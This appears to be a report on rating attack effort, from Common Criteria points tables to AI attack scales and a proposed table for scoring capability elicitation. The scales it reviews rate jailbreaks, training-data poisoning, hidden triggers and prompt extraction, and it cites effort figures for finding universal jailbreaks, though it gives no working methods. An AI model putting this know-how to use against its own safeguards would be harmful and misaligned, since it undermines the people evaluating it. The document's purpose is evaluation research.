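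Eleven years of public study had not been enough, and it is hard to say how much would be, because the number of years doesn't show how many people looked or whether they knew the right branch of mathematics. Factoring has received far more attention, which is a good reason to trust RSA's rating more, but nobody can convert that attention into a probability that the rating is right.

Estimates of the resources needed to break RSA with a quantum computer have fallen more gradually. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take 20 million noisy qubits. Qubits are the basic units of a quantum computer, and noisy ones make frequent errors that the machine has to correct. The number of qubits multiplied by the time they are in use was about a hundred times lower than in comparable earlier estimates. *How to factor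 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week.

| Estimate | Qubits | Time | Qubits × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million qubit-hours |
| 2025 | Less than 1 million | Less than a week | Less than 168 million qubit-hours |

The later attack needs a machine one-twentieth the size, but it may run so much longer that the product of size and time is nearly unchanged. An attacker who can build only a small machine is much closer to success, but one who rents a large machine by the hour may save nothing. A single number that multiplies hardware by time would not show the improvement.

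Both figures are calculations about machines that nobody has built, and they assume particular error rates and speeds. RSA-2048 has kept its 112-bit rating throughout because the rating covers only attacks with ordinary computers. A reader who doesn't know this could easily think that nothing had changed.

### The objection to adding points

Critics of points tables can accept the rating of every individual factor and still object to the total. The levels of expertise are ordered categories. An expert is more skilled than a proficient person, but the definitions don't specify how much more skilled, or how many weeks of work the difference is equivalent to, and adding the points requires both figures.

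Suppose attack A needs an expert with standard equipment, and attack B needs a proficient person with specialised equipment. In the general table, A scores 6 + 0 = 6 and B scores 3 + 4 = 7, so B looks slightly harder. If an expert scored 8 points instead of 6, and multiple experts 10 instead of 8, the levels would stay in the same order, but A would score 8 and look harder than B. The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer one set of points to the other.

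The published tables give expertise different weights. In the identification phase, an expert earns as many points as more than a month of work under the smartcard table, but less than half as many under the table for security boxes. Expertise may matter less for security boxes, but neither table is based on measurements.

CVSS has attracted the same criticism. Wunder and colleagues cite Spring and colleagues, who complained that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

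Adding the points would make sense if each point reduced the number of capable attackers by the same proportion and the factors were independent. But the factors are often correlated. Most people who own a laser workstation for attacking chips also know how to use it, or employ someone who does. If an attack already requires an expert in this field, also requiring a laser may exclude few additional people, but it still adds its full points to the score.

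Money causes a further problem because it can replace several of the factors. For example, the ROCA attack on a 2,048-bit key takes up to 141 years on one core. On 1,000 rented cores, it takes up to 51 days and scores 8 points for time in the exploitation phase of the smartcard table. On 10,000 cores, it takes about five days and scores 4, but costs about the same because the attacker pays by the core-hour. An attacker can also hire an expert. The attack still scores the points for expertise, but those points no longer show that a rich amateur couldn't carry it out.

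An AI assistant could make expertise easy for almost everyone to get. In the network storage example, suppose an AI model lets a proficient person do in one week the work that took the expert three. Time now scores 1 and expertise 3, so the total falls from 18 to 12. If the evaluator also counts a program that anyone can get from a model as standard equipment, the total falls to 8, and the device fails at every level.

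The table can represent this change only if somebody scores the attack again. Evaluators would also have to agree on how to classify a person who knows little but has a very capable assistant. The definitions describe what the attacker knows, so this person would count as a layman. The resulting warning is correct if the assistant can do the work and a false alarm otherwise.

Defenders of points tables see them as conventions that experts negotiated and can revise, and don't claim that they are measurements. On this view, smartcards and security boxes can reasonably have different points because specialists adjusted each table to the attacks they knew. ENISA's dates for mature attacks serve the same purpose, so that skills that have become common stop earning credit. In difficult cases, the developer can also dispute the total, and the certification body decides.

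This is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, because a convention can treat products fairly if everyone applies it in the same way. People who consulted the CVSS documentation got better results, which suggests that written guidance helps. The answer is less convincing as a reason to believe that the right products pass. The arguments take place in private, so outsiders can't learn from earlier decisions. The developer takes part and usually benefits from a higher score, while nobody represents the future attacker. Patel notes that economists have long criticised letting the developer choose and pay the laboratory.

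heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that the BSI, the German certification body, issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software after EUCLEAK. According to the BSI, German official documents did not use the affected combination of chip and software, heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports. The certification process began to correct the problem only after an outside researcher found the flaw, 14 years after it first appeared.

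## Attack-effort ratings already tried on AI systems

Several groups have tried to rate attacks on AI systems, and each had to decide how to combine different kinds of effort. A French working group averages them, a team at Ben-Gurion University multiplies them, and a third group concluded that it could not combine them. These scales rate attacks on an AI system, such as tampering with its training data, rather than the effort needed to draw out a capability. The two overlap in jailbreaks, where someone gets a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse.

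### An average of five criteria

The scale most like the Common Criteria's comes from *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by the French AI association Hub France IA and the French cybersecurity organisation Campus Cyber. It rates the "technical ease" of an attack on five criteria. A high score means an easy attack, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to attack potential.

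| Criterion | 1 (hard) | 2 | 3 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to months | Days to a week | Hours to a day |
| Resources | Those of a state | Those of an organised group | Those of an amateur |
| Expertise | Very advanced skills or purpose-built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | None |
| Knowledge of the system | Complete | Some | None |
| Access | Administrator or similar | Ordinary internal user | General public |

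The rating is the average of the five scores, rounded to Low (1), Medium (2) or High (3). An attack that needs the resources of a state but is otherwise as easy as possible scores (3 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds to High. A small company using the scale would conclude that the attack is easy to carry out, even though only an intelligence agency has the resources for it.

No single requirement can make an attack hard on this scale. To be rated Low, an attack needs a total of 7 or less, so at least three of the five criteria must score 1. An attack that takes months, a state's resources and very advanced skills, but no inside knowledge or special access, totals 9 (an average of 1.8) and is rated Medium. Of the 243 possible combinations of scores, 201 (83%) are rated Medium.

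The problem also appears in the working group's own ratings. Ten of the attacks it scored are shown here with their averages.

| Attack | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Average | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a language model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | High |
| Altering the documents a model looks up | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | High |
| Corrupting a chatbot through its conversations | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | High |
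| Corrupting training data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Planting a hidden trigger in training data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Extracting a model's hidden instructions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Reconstructing training data | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | Medium |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | Medium |
| Checking whether a record was in the training data | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | Medium |
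| Fooling a model with altered inputs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | Medium |

The second attack targets a system that looks up passages in a database before it answers. According to the working group, the attacker needs a high-privilege internal account to alter the database. Getting that account may be the hardest part for an outsider, but this requirement lowers the average by only 0.4.

A simple alternative would be to use the lowest of the five scores as the rating, which would make five of the ten attacks Low and the other five Medium. But this would treat an attack with one difficult requirement the same as an attack with five.

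Adding points has much the same weakness, because an average is a sum divided by the number of factors. In the general Common Criteria table, an attack that needs several kinds of bespoke equipment but is otherwise trivial scores 9 points, which is still Basic. The Common Criteria reduce the problem by giving the factors different weights and disregarding the total when an attack isn't practical where the product will be used. The French scale weights its criteria equally and has no such override.

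The method is also hard to apply consistently. The working group's explanation of it gives 3 on every criterion to an attack that corrupts a public chatbot through its retraining data. A later fact sheet describes nearly the same attack, with Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the example, but gives it 2 for both resources and access. An access score of 2 means the attacker needs an internal account, although ordinary Twitter users corrupted Tay in 2016. The averages are 3.0 and 2.6, which both count as High, so the final ratings don't show the disagreement.

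The sheet on altered inputs is similarly puzzling. It describes an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor its parameters, but scores knowledge at 1, the level for an attacker who needs complete knowledge. Changing this score to 3 would raise the average from 1.8 to 2.2 but leave the rating at Medium. The bands are so broad that two evaluators can disagree about the attack and still give it the same rating.

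Hub France IA calls the estimates subjective and asks readers to adapt them to their own organisation. It says the time criterion is particularly fragile, because an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may take less now. The scale is probably good enough to start a discussion about which attacks deserve attention, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular attacker could carry one out.

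### Existing vulnerability scores

Another option is to use the scores that companies already apply to software flaws. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested this with four scoring systems on 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types.

| System | What the rater judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
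| CVSS | Conditions for the attack and its effects | Score out of 10 |
| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability | Average out of 10 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 15 factors, including the attacker's skill and the ease of exploitation | Likelihood multiplied by impact |
| SSVC | Whether a working attack exists, whether it can run automatically, and how much harm it does | One of four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate" |

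Mansour Bahar and Wazan had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rate the attacks, because they expected a fully manual assessment to take months or years. They averaged the three systems' ratings and checked the reasoning themselves. The ratings varied little between attacks, and they concluded that many of the factors are poorly suited to language models. The more general factors separated the attacks better than those with a few fixed values, such as the factors in CVSS.

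Their jailbreak results show how close the scores can be. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

| System | Eight white-box jailbreaks | Eight black-box jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | 5.8 to 7.8 | 6.6 to 7.8 |
| CVSS | 6.9 to 8.5 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 1.9 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 3.8 |

The average DREAD score is 6.8 for the white-box attacks and 7.2 for the black-box ones. When a developer keeps its model's internals secret, a white-box attacker first has to steal the model or find a similar one to practise on. That can take far more effort, yet the averages differ by only 0.4. DREAD combines effort and damage in one score, so a harder attack can score as high as an easier one if it does more harm.

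The low variation may also come partly from the study's method. Averaging three raters' scores pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The attacks came from published research, and researchers mostly publish attacks that work, so a sample with more failures might have produced a wider range. It is therefore hard to say how much of the low variation the scoring systems caused.

The human checks affected the scores too. GPT-4o wrongly scored "discoverability" by how well researchers knew about an attack, and lowered its score from 8 to 5 after a correction. When it gave two attacks identical scores, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked it for distinct evaluations. It then changed several values, but one would expect that whether or not the attacks really differed. Some disagreements between the three systems were matters of judgement, such as their ratings of 5, 6 and 8 for the damage from one attack.

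To validate the method, the researchers compared the AI ratings with official ones for nine older software flaws. The CVSS settings matched completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC settings did so for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original ratings. The CVSS result may overstate the method's accuracy, because the official scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training.

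The CVSS results also contain an arithmetic error. Four white-box jailbreaks have identical settings on every factor, but three are listed at 7.5 and the fourth at 7.1. CVSS uses a fixed formula, so all four should score 7.5. The error doesn't change the overall finding, but it is a good reason to publish the factor scores as well as the total. Human raters also disagree about CVSS scores, so using people instead of AI systems would not necessarily have produced a more reliable ranking.

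### Keeping the measurements separate

*RMF* (2024) describes a Risk Measurement Framework whose designers tried to measure attack effort instead of estimating it by judgement. They trained a small model to recognise German road signs, then poisoned half of its training images to make it misclassify signs. The attack cut accuracy from 94% to 6%. The researchers recorded three kinds of effort and one measure of damage.

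| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | 21 |
| Time, including training the model | 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor and 8,138 megabytes of graphics memory |
| Damage | 4.62 |

The researchers wanted a single value for effort but decided that no consistent measure could cover steps, seconds and megabytes, so they left the numbers separate. This avoids the arbitrary conversions between units in a points table, but it often leaves no way to rank two attacks. For example, *RMF* would not show whether an attack that took 10 steps and five hours was harder than the one that took 21 steps and 17 minutes.

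The measurements also have problems. The number of steps combines what the attacker has to know (10 steps), what they have to do to reach their goal (6) and how they target particular images (5). Choosing a type of attack and writing an optimisation program each count as one step, although the first might take a minute and the second a week. The researchers cite an older edition of the smartcard rules in connection with the steps, but the smartcard method gives more points to harder requirements.

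The computing figure records what the attack used on one computer, whose graphics card has about 8 gigabytes of memory, although it is meant to be the minimum hardware the attack needs. Machine learning software often reserves nearly all the available memory whether it needs it or not, so a cheaper card might have been enough. In this report's terms, the researchers measured spent effort and presented it as required effort. The 17 minutes also leave out the time spent learning about the attack and writing the code.

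Even the damage value is hard to reproduce. According to the description, the researchers subtracted each of four performance measures from 1 and added the results. With the published figures, this gives 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89, and the total cannot exceed 4. Either the description is incomplete or the calculation is wrong.

*RMF* covers one attack on one undefended model, so there was nothing to compare its effort figures with. It says comparisons will become possible as people measure more attacks. That seems right for repeated versions of the same attack on similar models, but for attacks of different kinds, more data won't show how many minutes one step should count as.

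### Multiplying the factors

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, combine the factors by multiplication. The owner of an AI system chooses a type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and fills in a questionnaire about the system. The answers become scores from 0 to 1 for conditions an attack might need, such as being able to alter the training data or see the model's confidence in its answers. For each attack, the feasibility is the product of the relevant scores:

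feasibility = score 1 × score 2 × score 3 × …

A requirement the attacker cannot meet scores 0, which makes the whole product 0. This solves the problem with the French average, as some invented scores show.

| Scores for the attack's requirements | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

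The last two rows show a new problem. If an evaluator splits one requirement into two and gives each the original score, the attack looks only half as feasible. The Common Criteria have rules against this, and such rules are at least as necessary when scores are multiplied. Multiplying scores, like adding points, also overstates the attack's difficulty when requirements tend to go together, such as reading and altering a company's training data.

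Shapira and colleagues add overrides for some cases. For example, if the system shows only its final decisions, they set the risk to zero for attacks that need its confidence scores, even when none of the factor scores is zero. This resembles the Common Criteria's rule for impractical attacks.

FRAME then takes the logarithm of the feasibility and rescales it so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. For example, feasibilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 become about 1, 0.5 and 0. If the owner makes every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled values barely change. The values therefore rank the attacks on one system by ease but don't measure how hard any of them is.

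FRAME multiplies the rescaled feasibility by the attack's success rate in published research and by its impact on the system to get a final risk score out of 10. The success rates come from a database that ChatGPT compiled from academic papers. A manual check of 50 entries gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Attacks that work are more likely to be published, so the rates may also be too high for ordinary conditions.

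Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including an email malware filter and software that steers traffic in a mobile network. One system ranked product reviews on a shopping site, and the assumed attacker could post reviews as an ordinary buyer. The two highest-rated attacks, at 5.98 and 5.59, manipulated the review ranking. Attacks that slowed the system or copied the model scored between 2.68 and 2.85. The system's owners agreed with this order, because misleading reviews could harm buyers and sellers and damage trust in the site.

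Across the six systems, three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the experts saw FRAME's answers before giving their opinion, and they discussed each case and completed the questionnaire together. Nobody knows whether they would have produced the same rankings on their own or agreed with one another. A better test would ask each expert to rank the attacks separately before seeing the scores.

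The experts suggested that the questionnaire also ask how many queries an attack needs, because an attacker who sends very many is more likely to be noticed. Without that question, an attack that takes a million queries can look as feasible as one that takes ten, if both need the same kind of access.

### Hours of work and tiers of attackers

People who test the safeguards on AI models sometimes report effort more simply, in hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests, so an attacker doesn't need to start again for each question.

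These figures are easy to understand and show that the time to a first success rose roughly fortyfold. A points table could miss this improvement, because both jailbreaks took less than a day and would score 0 for time in the general Common Criteria table. But the figures reflect the experience and tools of AISI's experts, and with only one success on each model, luck could have affected them a lot. A less skilled attacker might need weeks, or only minutes if somebody published the jailbreak.

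When testers don't find the attack they are looking for, their hours measure only the effort they spent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, about 16 hours each, attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. One expert working full-time for a year and a half would put in the same hours, but could build on earlier failures in a way that 183 people working mostly alone could not. The total also counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's.

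RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers rather than attacks. Its study of how to prevent the theft of advanced AI models, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defines five tiers of attacker capacity.

| Tier | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
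| OC3 | Attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The tiers describe assumed effort. Each tier specifies staff, time and money together, which avoids trading one factor for another and lets an evaluator ask whether a team with those resources could succeed. The Common Criteria leave out the number of people and the budget.

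Real attackers don't always fit these packages. The criminal group in the web server example, with its $20,000 budget, falls between OC2 and OC3. A rich amateur would have the budget of a high tier and the skills of a low one. RAND designed the tiers for theft, where attackers need to get past a company's security. Someone who only wants to misuse a public model may need very different skills, so the tiers would need new descriptions of expertise before evaluators could use them for elicitation.

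## Building a points table for capability elicitation

The table below rates the work of eliciting a model's capability, which is not covered by RAND's tiers, which describe attackers, or the French scale, which describes attacks. The table is an illustration made for this report. No laboratory or regulator uses it, and nobody has checked whether two evaluators would score the same work similarly.

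The points come unchanged from the identification column of ENISA's smartcard table. They have no special authority for AI models, but nobody could have picked them to favour a particular AI result.

### What the score describes

Common Criteria attack potential measures the effort a successful attack requires. After a null result, evaluators can score only the effort they spent. Both scores can use the same factors, but each needs the label "required" or "spent" because the counting rules differ.

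| | Null result | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Effort scored | Spent | Required |
| Work that led nowhere | Counts | Does not count |
| Several methods tried | Score the whole campaign | Score the easiest one that worked |
| A high score suggests | A longer search | Fewer people able to do it |

A developer gains from a high score whether or not elicitation succeeds. A null result looks more reassuring after a long search, and a success looks less alarming if it took rare skills. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the levels.

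Many AI results are partial successes, such as a score of 60% on a test. The examples below treat reaching a given score as a success, so the points describe the effort required to reach it.

### Translating the factors

| Factor | Level | Meaning for elicitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than one hour | Working time of everyone involved, added together | 0 |
| | Less than one day | | 1 |
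| | Less than one week | | 2 |
| | Less than one month | | 3 |
| | More than one month | | 5 |
| | More than four months | | 6 |
| Expertise | Layman | Can type requests into a chat window | 0 |
| | Proficient | Can follow published elicitation methods, or has working knowledge of the task's field | 2 |
| | Expert | Can devise new elicitation methods, or can judge difficult answers in the task's field | 5 |
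| | Multiple experts | Both kinds of expert, for different steps | 7 |
| Knowledge of the model | Public | Anyone can find it, for example in the documentation | 0 |
| | Shared by the developer | Partners get it under a non-disclosure agreement | 2 |
| | Internal | Only certain teams at the developer have it | 4 |
| Access | Public | Anyone can get it | 0 |
| | Restricted | Customers or researchers get it under an agreement | 2 |
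| | Sensitive | A few named organisations get it under a specific contract | 5 |
| | Critical | It never leaves the developer | 9 |
| Compute and tools | None | A chat window is enough | 0 |
| | Standard | Up to €10,000 of computing, with public tools | 1 |
| | Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 of computing | 3 |
| | Bespoke | More than €200,000 of computing, or a private scaffold that outsiders cannot get | 5 |
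| | Multiple bespoke | Both of these, for different steps | 7 |

ENISA's first factor is elapsed time. Calendar time is a poor measure of elicitation effort because teams differ in size and many copies of a model can run at once, so this table adds up people's working time and counts machine time under the last factor. One person working for four days scores 2, while ten people working for four days each put in forty working days, or two months, and score 5.

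Calendar time still matters, because ten people working for one week have little chance to build on each other's discoveries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that longer periods let outside evaluators design their own tests, fix faults and run the tests again. These evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days before a model's release. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators should therefore report the calendar period next to the score.

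Expertise covers two fields because AISI observed that people differ both in their ability to apply elicitation techniques and in their knowledge of the subject. The table uses ENISA's boundary between proficient and expert. A project that needs an expert in machine learning and another in chemistry scores 7 points, because the two fields are different enough.

Knowledge of the model means facts such as how the developer trained it to use tools or manage long conversations. The smartcard table has two higher levels, worth 6 and 9 points, for closely guarded secrets. An evaluator could add these levels if a method depended on such a secret.

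Access is the hardest factor to translate. Charnock and colleagues place grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's internal values, between black-box and white-box access. They count the ability to fine-tune as white-box access. ENISA's rule for open samples sets the points by how closely the developer guards the sample. This works better than giving more points for deeper access, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and get the deepest access for free.

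| Kind of access | Open-weight model | Typical closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0 if the developer sells it to everyone, otherwise 2 |
| A version without safeguards | 0 if somebody has published one | 5 |
| The weights (the model's parameters) | 0 | 9 |

A model version without safeguards is the closest equivalent of an open sample, because it saves evaluators the work of getting round refusals. If the team succeeds, the evaluator can follow ENISA and calculate the score with and without that version, then use the lower total. If the result is null, there is no successful method to rescore, so the evaluator scores the access the team used.

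The smartcard table also includes a factor for the number of cards an attack destroys. Capability elicitation has no equivalent because testing a model does not use it up.

### What the security factors omit

The five factors leave out which methods the evaluators tried and how well they carried them out, though the evidence suggests that these can matter more than anything in the table.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways for an AI agent to improve itself at computer security puzzles from a competition for high school students. The team used an open-weight model and allowed each method 8 hours on an H100 AI processor, at a cost of less than $36. With its original scaffold, the agent solved an average of 58% of the 36 test puzzles in a single attempt. The best method raised this to above 81%, a relative increase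 of more than 40%.

| Method | What the budget allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start again after a failure | Up to 33 attempts | Large gain that levels off |
| Allow more steps per attempt | 5 attempts of 50 steps, instead of 33 attempts of 20 | Large gain that levels off |
| Let the model revise its prompt after each failure | Up to 15 attempts | Largest gain |
| Train the model on its own successes | One round of training, then up to 3 attempts | Gain, but less varied answers after longer training |
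| Let the model redesign its scaffold | A few rounds of about 2 hours each | Gain, but erratic from round to round |

Every method used public information, a public model and less than €10,000 of computing, so all get the same points for knowledge, access and compute. Fifteen attempts with revised prompts did better than 33 attempts with the same prompt, but the table cannot show this difference. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" way to quantify how far attackers can improve an agent.

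The 40% gain depends partly on how the researchers counted. The 58% is for a single attempt, while the figures for methods that try again count a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds. The gains were smaller when the agent had only one attempt. An attacker working on a copied file can keep trying, but one facing a login page that locks after a few failures cannot. Extra attempts and extra steps also helped on two other sets of puzzles. But the team compared all five methods only on the high school puzzles and with a single model, so the ranking may not hold for harder tasks or current models.

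The table counts money spent on computing instead of the price of the machines, which ENISA uses for equipment, because people may need expensive machines only briefly. Wei and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the model on 16 H100s. These would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy, which would make them bespoke equipment, but the researchers needed them for only a few minutes.

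Davidson and colleagues found an equally loose link between cost and gain in techniques published up to 2023, which they sorted into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Showing a model a few solved examples improved its results on one group of language tests as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. The examples required no training, but they made each answer 5 to 50 times more expensive. Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers gave a similar gain on a maths test, but made each answer 200 times more expensive. This comparison is rough because the tests were different. Overall, techniques with larger gains did tend to cost more.

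An evaluator who tries each technique only separately may miss much of what a model can do, because combining techniques could add a great deal. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text improved maths test results as much as using more than 67 times the training compute would have. Also sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised that figure to more than 2,000 times.

More recent evidence supports this. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR found in 2024 that elicitation affected performance on certain agent tasks much more than the model version did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an improvement that took even less effort. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every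 move, and deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. Neither change would add a point for compute, but together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

These studies provide very little data on human work. Davidson and colleagues left labour out of their costs, Wei and colleagues let the agent improve without help, and OpenAI does not say how long its staff took to find the problem. Time and expertise account for up to 13 of the 33 points in the table, but there is no measurement of how much either improves elicitation.

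Doing more of the same work can also add points without adding much evidence. In Kaur's example from the start, one failure by a skilled campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failures in a row would cut the odds only to about an eighth. Yet those five campaigns take five times as much work and could easily score more points for time.

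An evaluator could add a sixth factor for methods, but a count would be easy to inflate because five versions of the same prompt could pass as five methods. A short written record is more useful. It should cover:

- which of Davidson and colleagues' five types of technique the team tried, and in which combinations;
- whether the score was still rising when the team stopped;
- how many attempts the model had, and whether it could start again after a failure;
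- how often the same procedure found a capability that the team knew was there.

The last item is a positive control. Suppose a colleague fine-tunes ten models to hide a skill, and the team's procedure recovers it in nine. If the procedure is equally good at finding the real capability and never reports one that is absent, a null result cuts the odds that the capability exists to a tenth of what they were. If it recovers the skill in five, a null result halves the odds. A planted skill may be easier to recover than a natural one, and ten trials give only a rough rate, but the recovery rate is still closer to what a reader wants to know than the number of hours spent.

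### Rules for applying the table

A null result should stay unrated, whatever its points total, if the model's tools were broken, if the model refused tasks it might have been able to do, or if the evaluators skipped a well-known public method. The last condition is included because a real attacker would not have to develop that method, and it would apply to many past evaluations. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier studies and system cards on security tasks, none of which let the model revise its prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold.

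They also recommend raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. This is good practice, but it would be too strict as a condition for a rating, because on some of AISI's cyber tasks models keep improving up to the largest budgets anyone has tried. The evaluator can instead limit the claim to the budget tested, for example by reporting that the model failed with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

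When elicitation succeeds, how the blocking rule applies depends on the attacker. If a capability appears only after someone fine-tunes the weights of a well-guarded closed model, an amateur cannot use it, even if the rest of the method is easy. A state that could steal the weights might be able to use the capability.

The points table also needs a rule for inherited scaffolds. Suppose a team spent five months building a private scaffold last year and now uses it on a new model for two weeks. ENISA's rule for a laboratory's own software allows the evaluator to score this in two ways, as long as the same work is not counted twice.

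| | Time | Compute and tools | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the scaffold as a tool | Two weeks: 3 | Bespoke: 5 | 8 |
| Count the work of building it | More than four months: 6 | Standard: 1 | 7 |

The first way is clearer, because the time score then measures work on the new model. Once somebody publishes an equivalent scaffold, the original counts as a standard tool and no longer receives credit. A scoring organisation would need to set a date for this change, as certification bodies do for mature smartcard attacks. An old scaffold also receives the same points whether or not it suits the new model, and OpenAI's experience shows that a poor match can hide most of a model's ability.

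When elicitation succeeds, the evaluator should give first discovery and reuse separate scores. ENISA adds the two, but a sum would stay high even after thousands of people could use the method. A null result has only a discovery score, because there is nothing to reuse.

### Scoring two results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

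ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort on each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

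All twelve runs cost between €10,000 and €200,000, so each scores 3 points for compute, although their results range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Spending more did not improve results, and the most expensive run reached only 35.2%, perhaps because a model that plans less wastes more moves.

The next table scores the first discovery of each result. ARC Prize does not disclose how long the harnesses took to build, who built the adapter, how skilled those people were, or how many other designs they tried, so the levels marked "assumed" are guesses for this example.

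| Factor | Disclosed? | Standard harness, 62.7% | Points | Provider Adapter, 99.9% | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No | Less than one month (assumed) | 3 | Less than one week (assumed) | 2 |
| Expertise | No | Proficient (assumed) | 2 | Expert (assumed) | 5 |
| Knowledge of the model | Partly | Public | 0 | Public (assumed) | 0 |
| Access | No | Public (assumed) | 0 | Public (assumed) | 0 |
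| Compute and tools | Cost of the runs only | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 3 |
| Total | | | 8 | | 10 |

The guesses for time and expertise are based on the work involved. Building an interface that works with every developer's models is fairly routine but probably takes a few weeks. The adapter's features need very little code, but somebody had to realise that they mattered. OpenAI says its staff found the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by studying failed games and comparing the harness with how the company trains and deploys its models. If finding it took inside knowledge, the adapter could score up to 4 points more.

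On these guesses, the adapter result took more effort to discover, by 10 points to 8, but that ranking depends on the weights. One change lowers the value for an expert from 5 to 3, which is modest given that the security-box table gives an expert only 2 points. The other raises "less than one month" from 3 to 4. Both changes keep all the levels in the same order.

| Points used | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Result that took more effort |
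|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcard points | 8 | 10 | Provider Adapter |
| Expert scores 3 instead of 5 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Less than one month scores 4 instead of 3 | 9 | 10 | Provider Adapter |
| Both changes | 9 | 8 | Standard harness |

The order stays the same under one of the changes alone but not under both together. This illustrates the earlier objection to adding scores across categories, that a two-point difference means very little when nobody can justify how the table weights skill against time.

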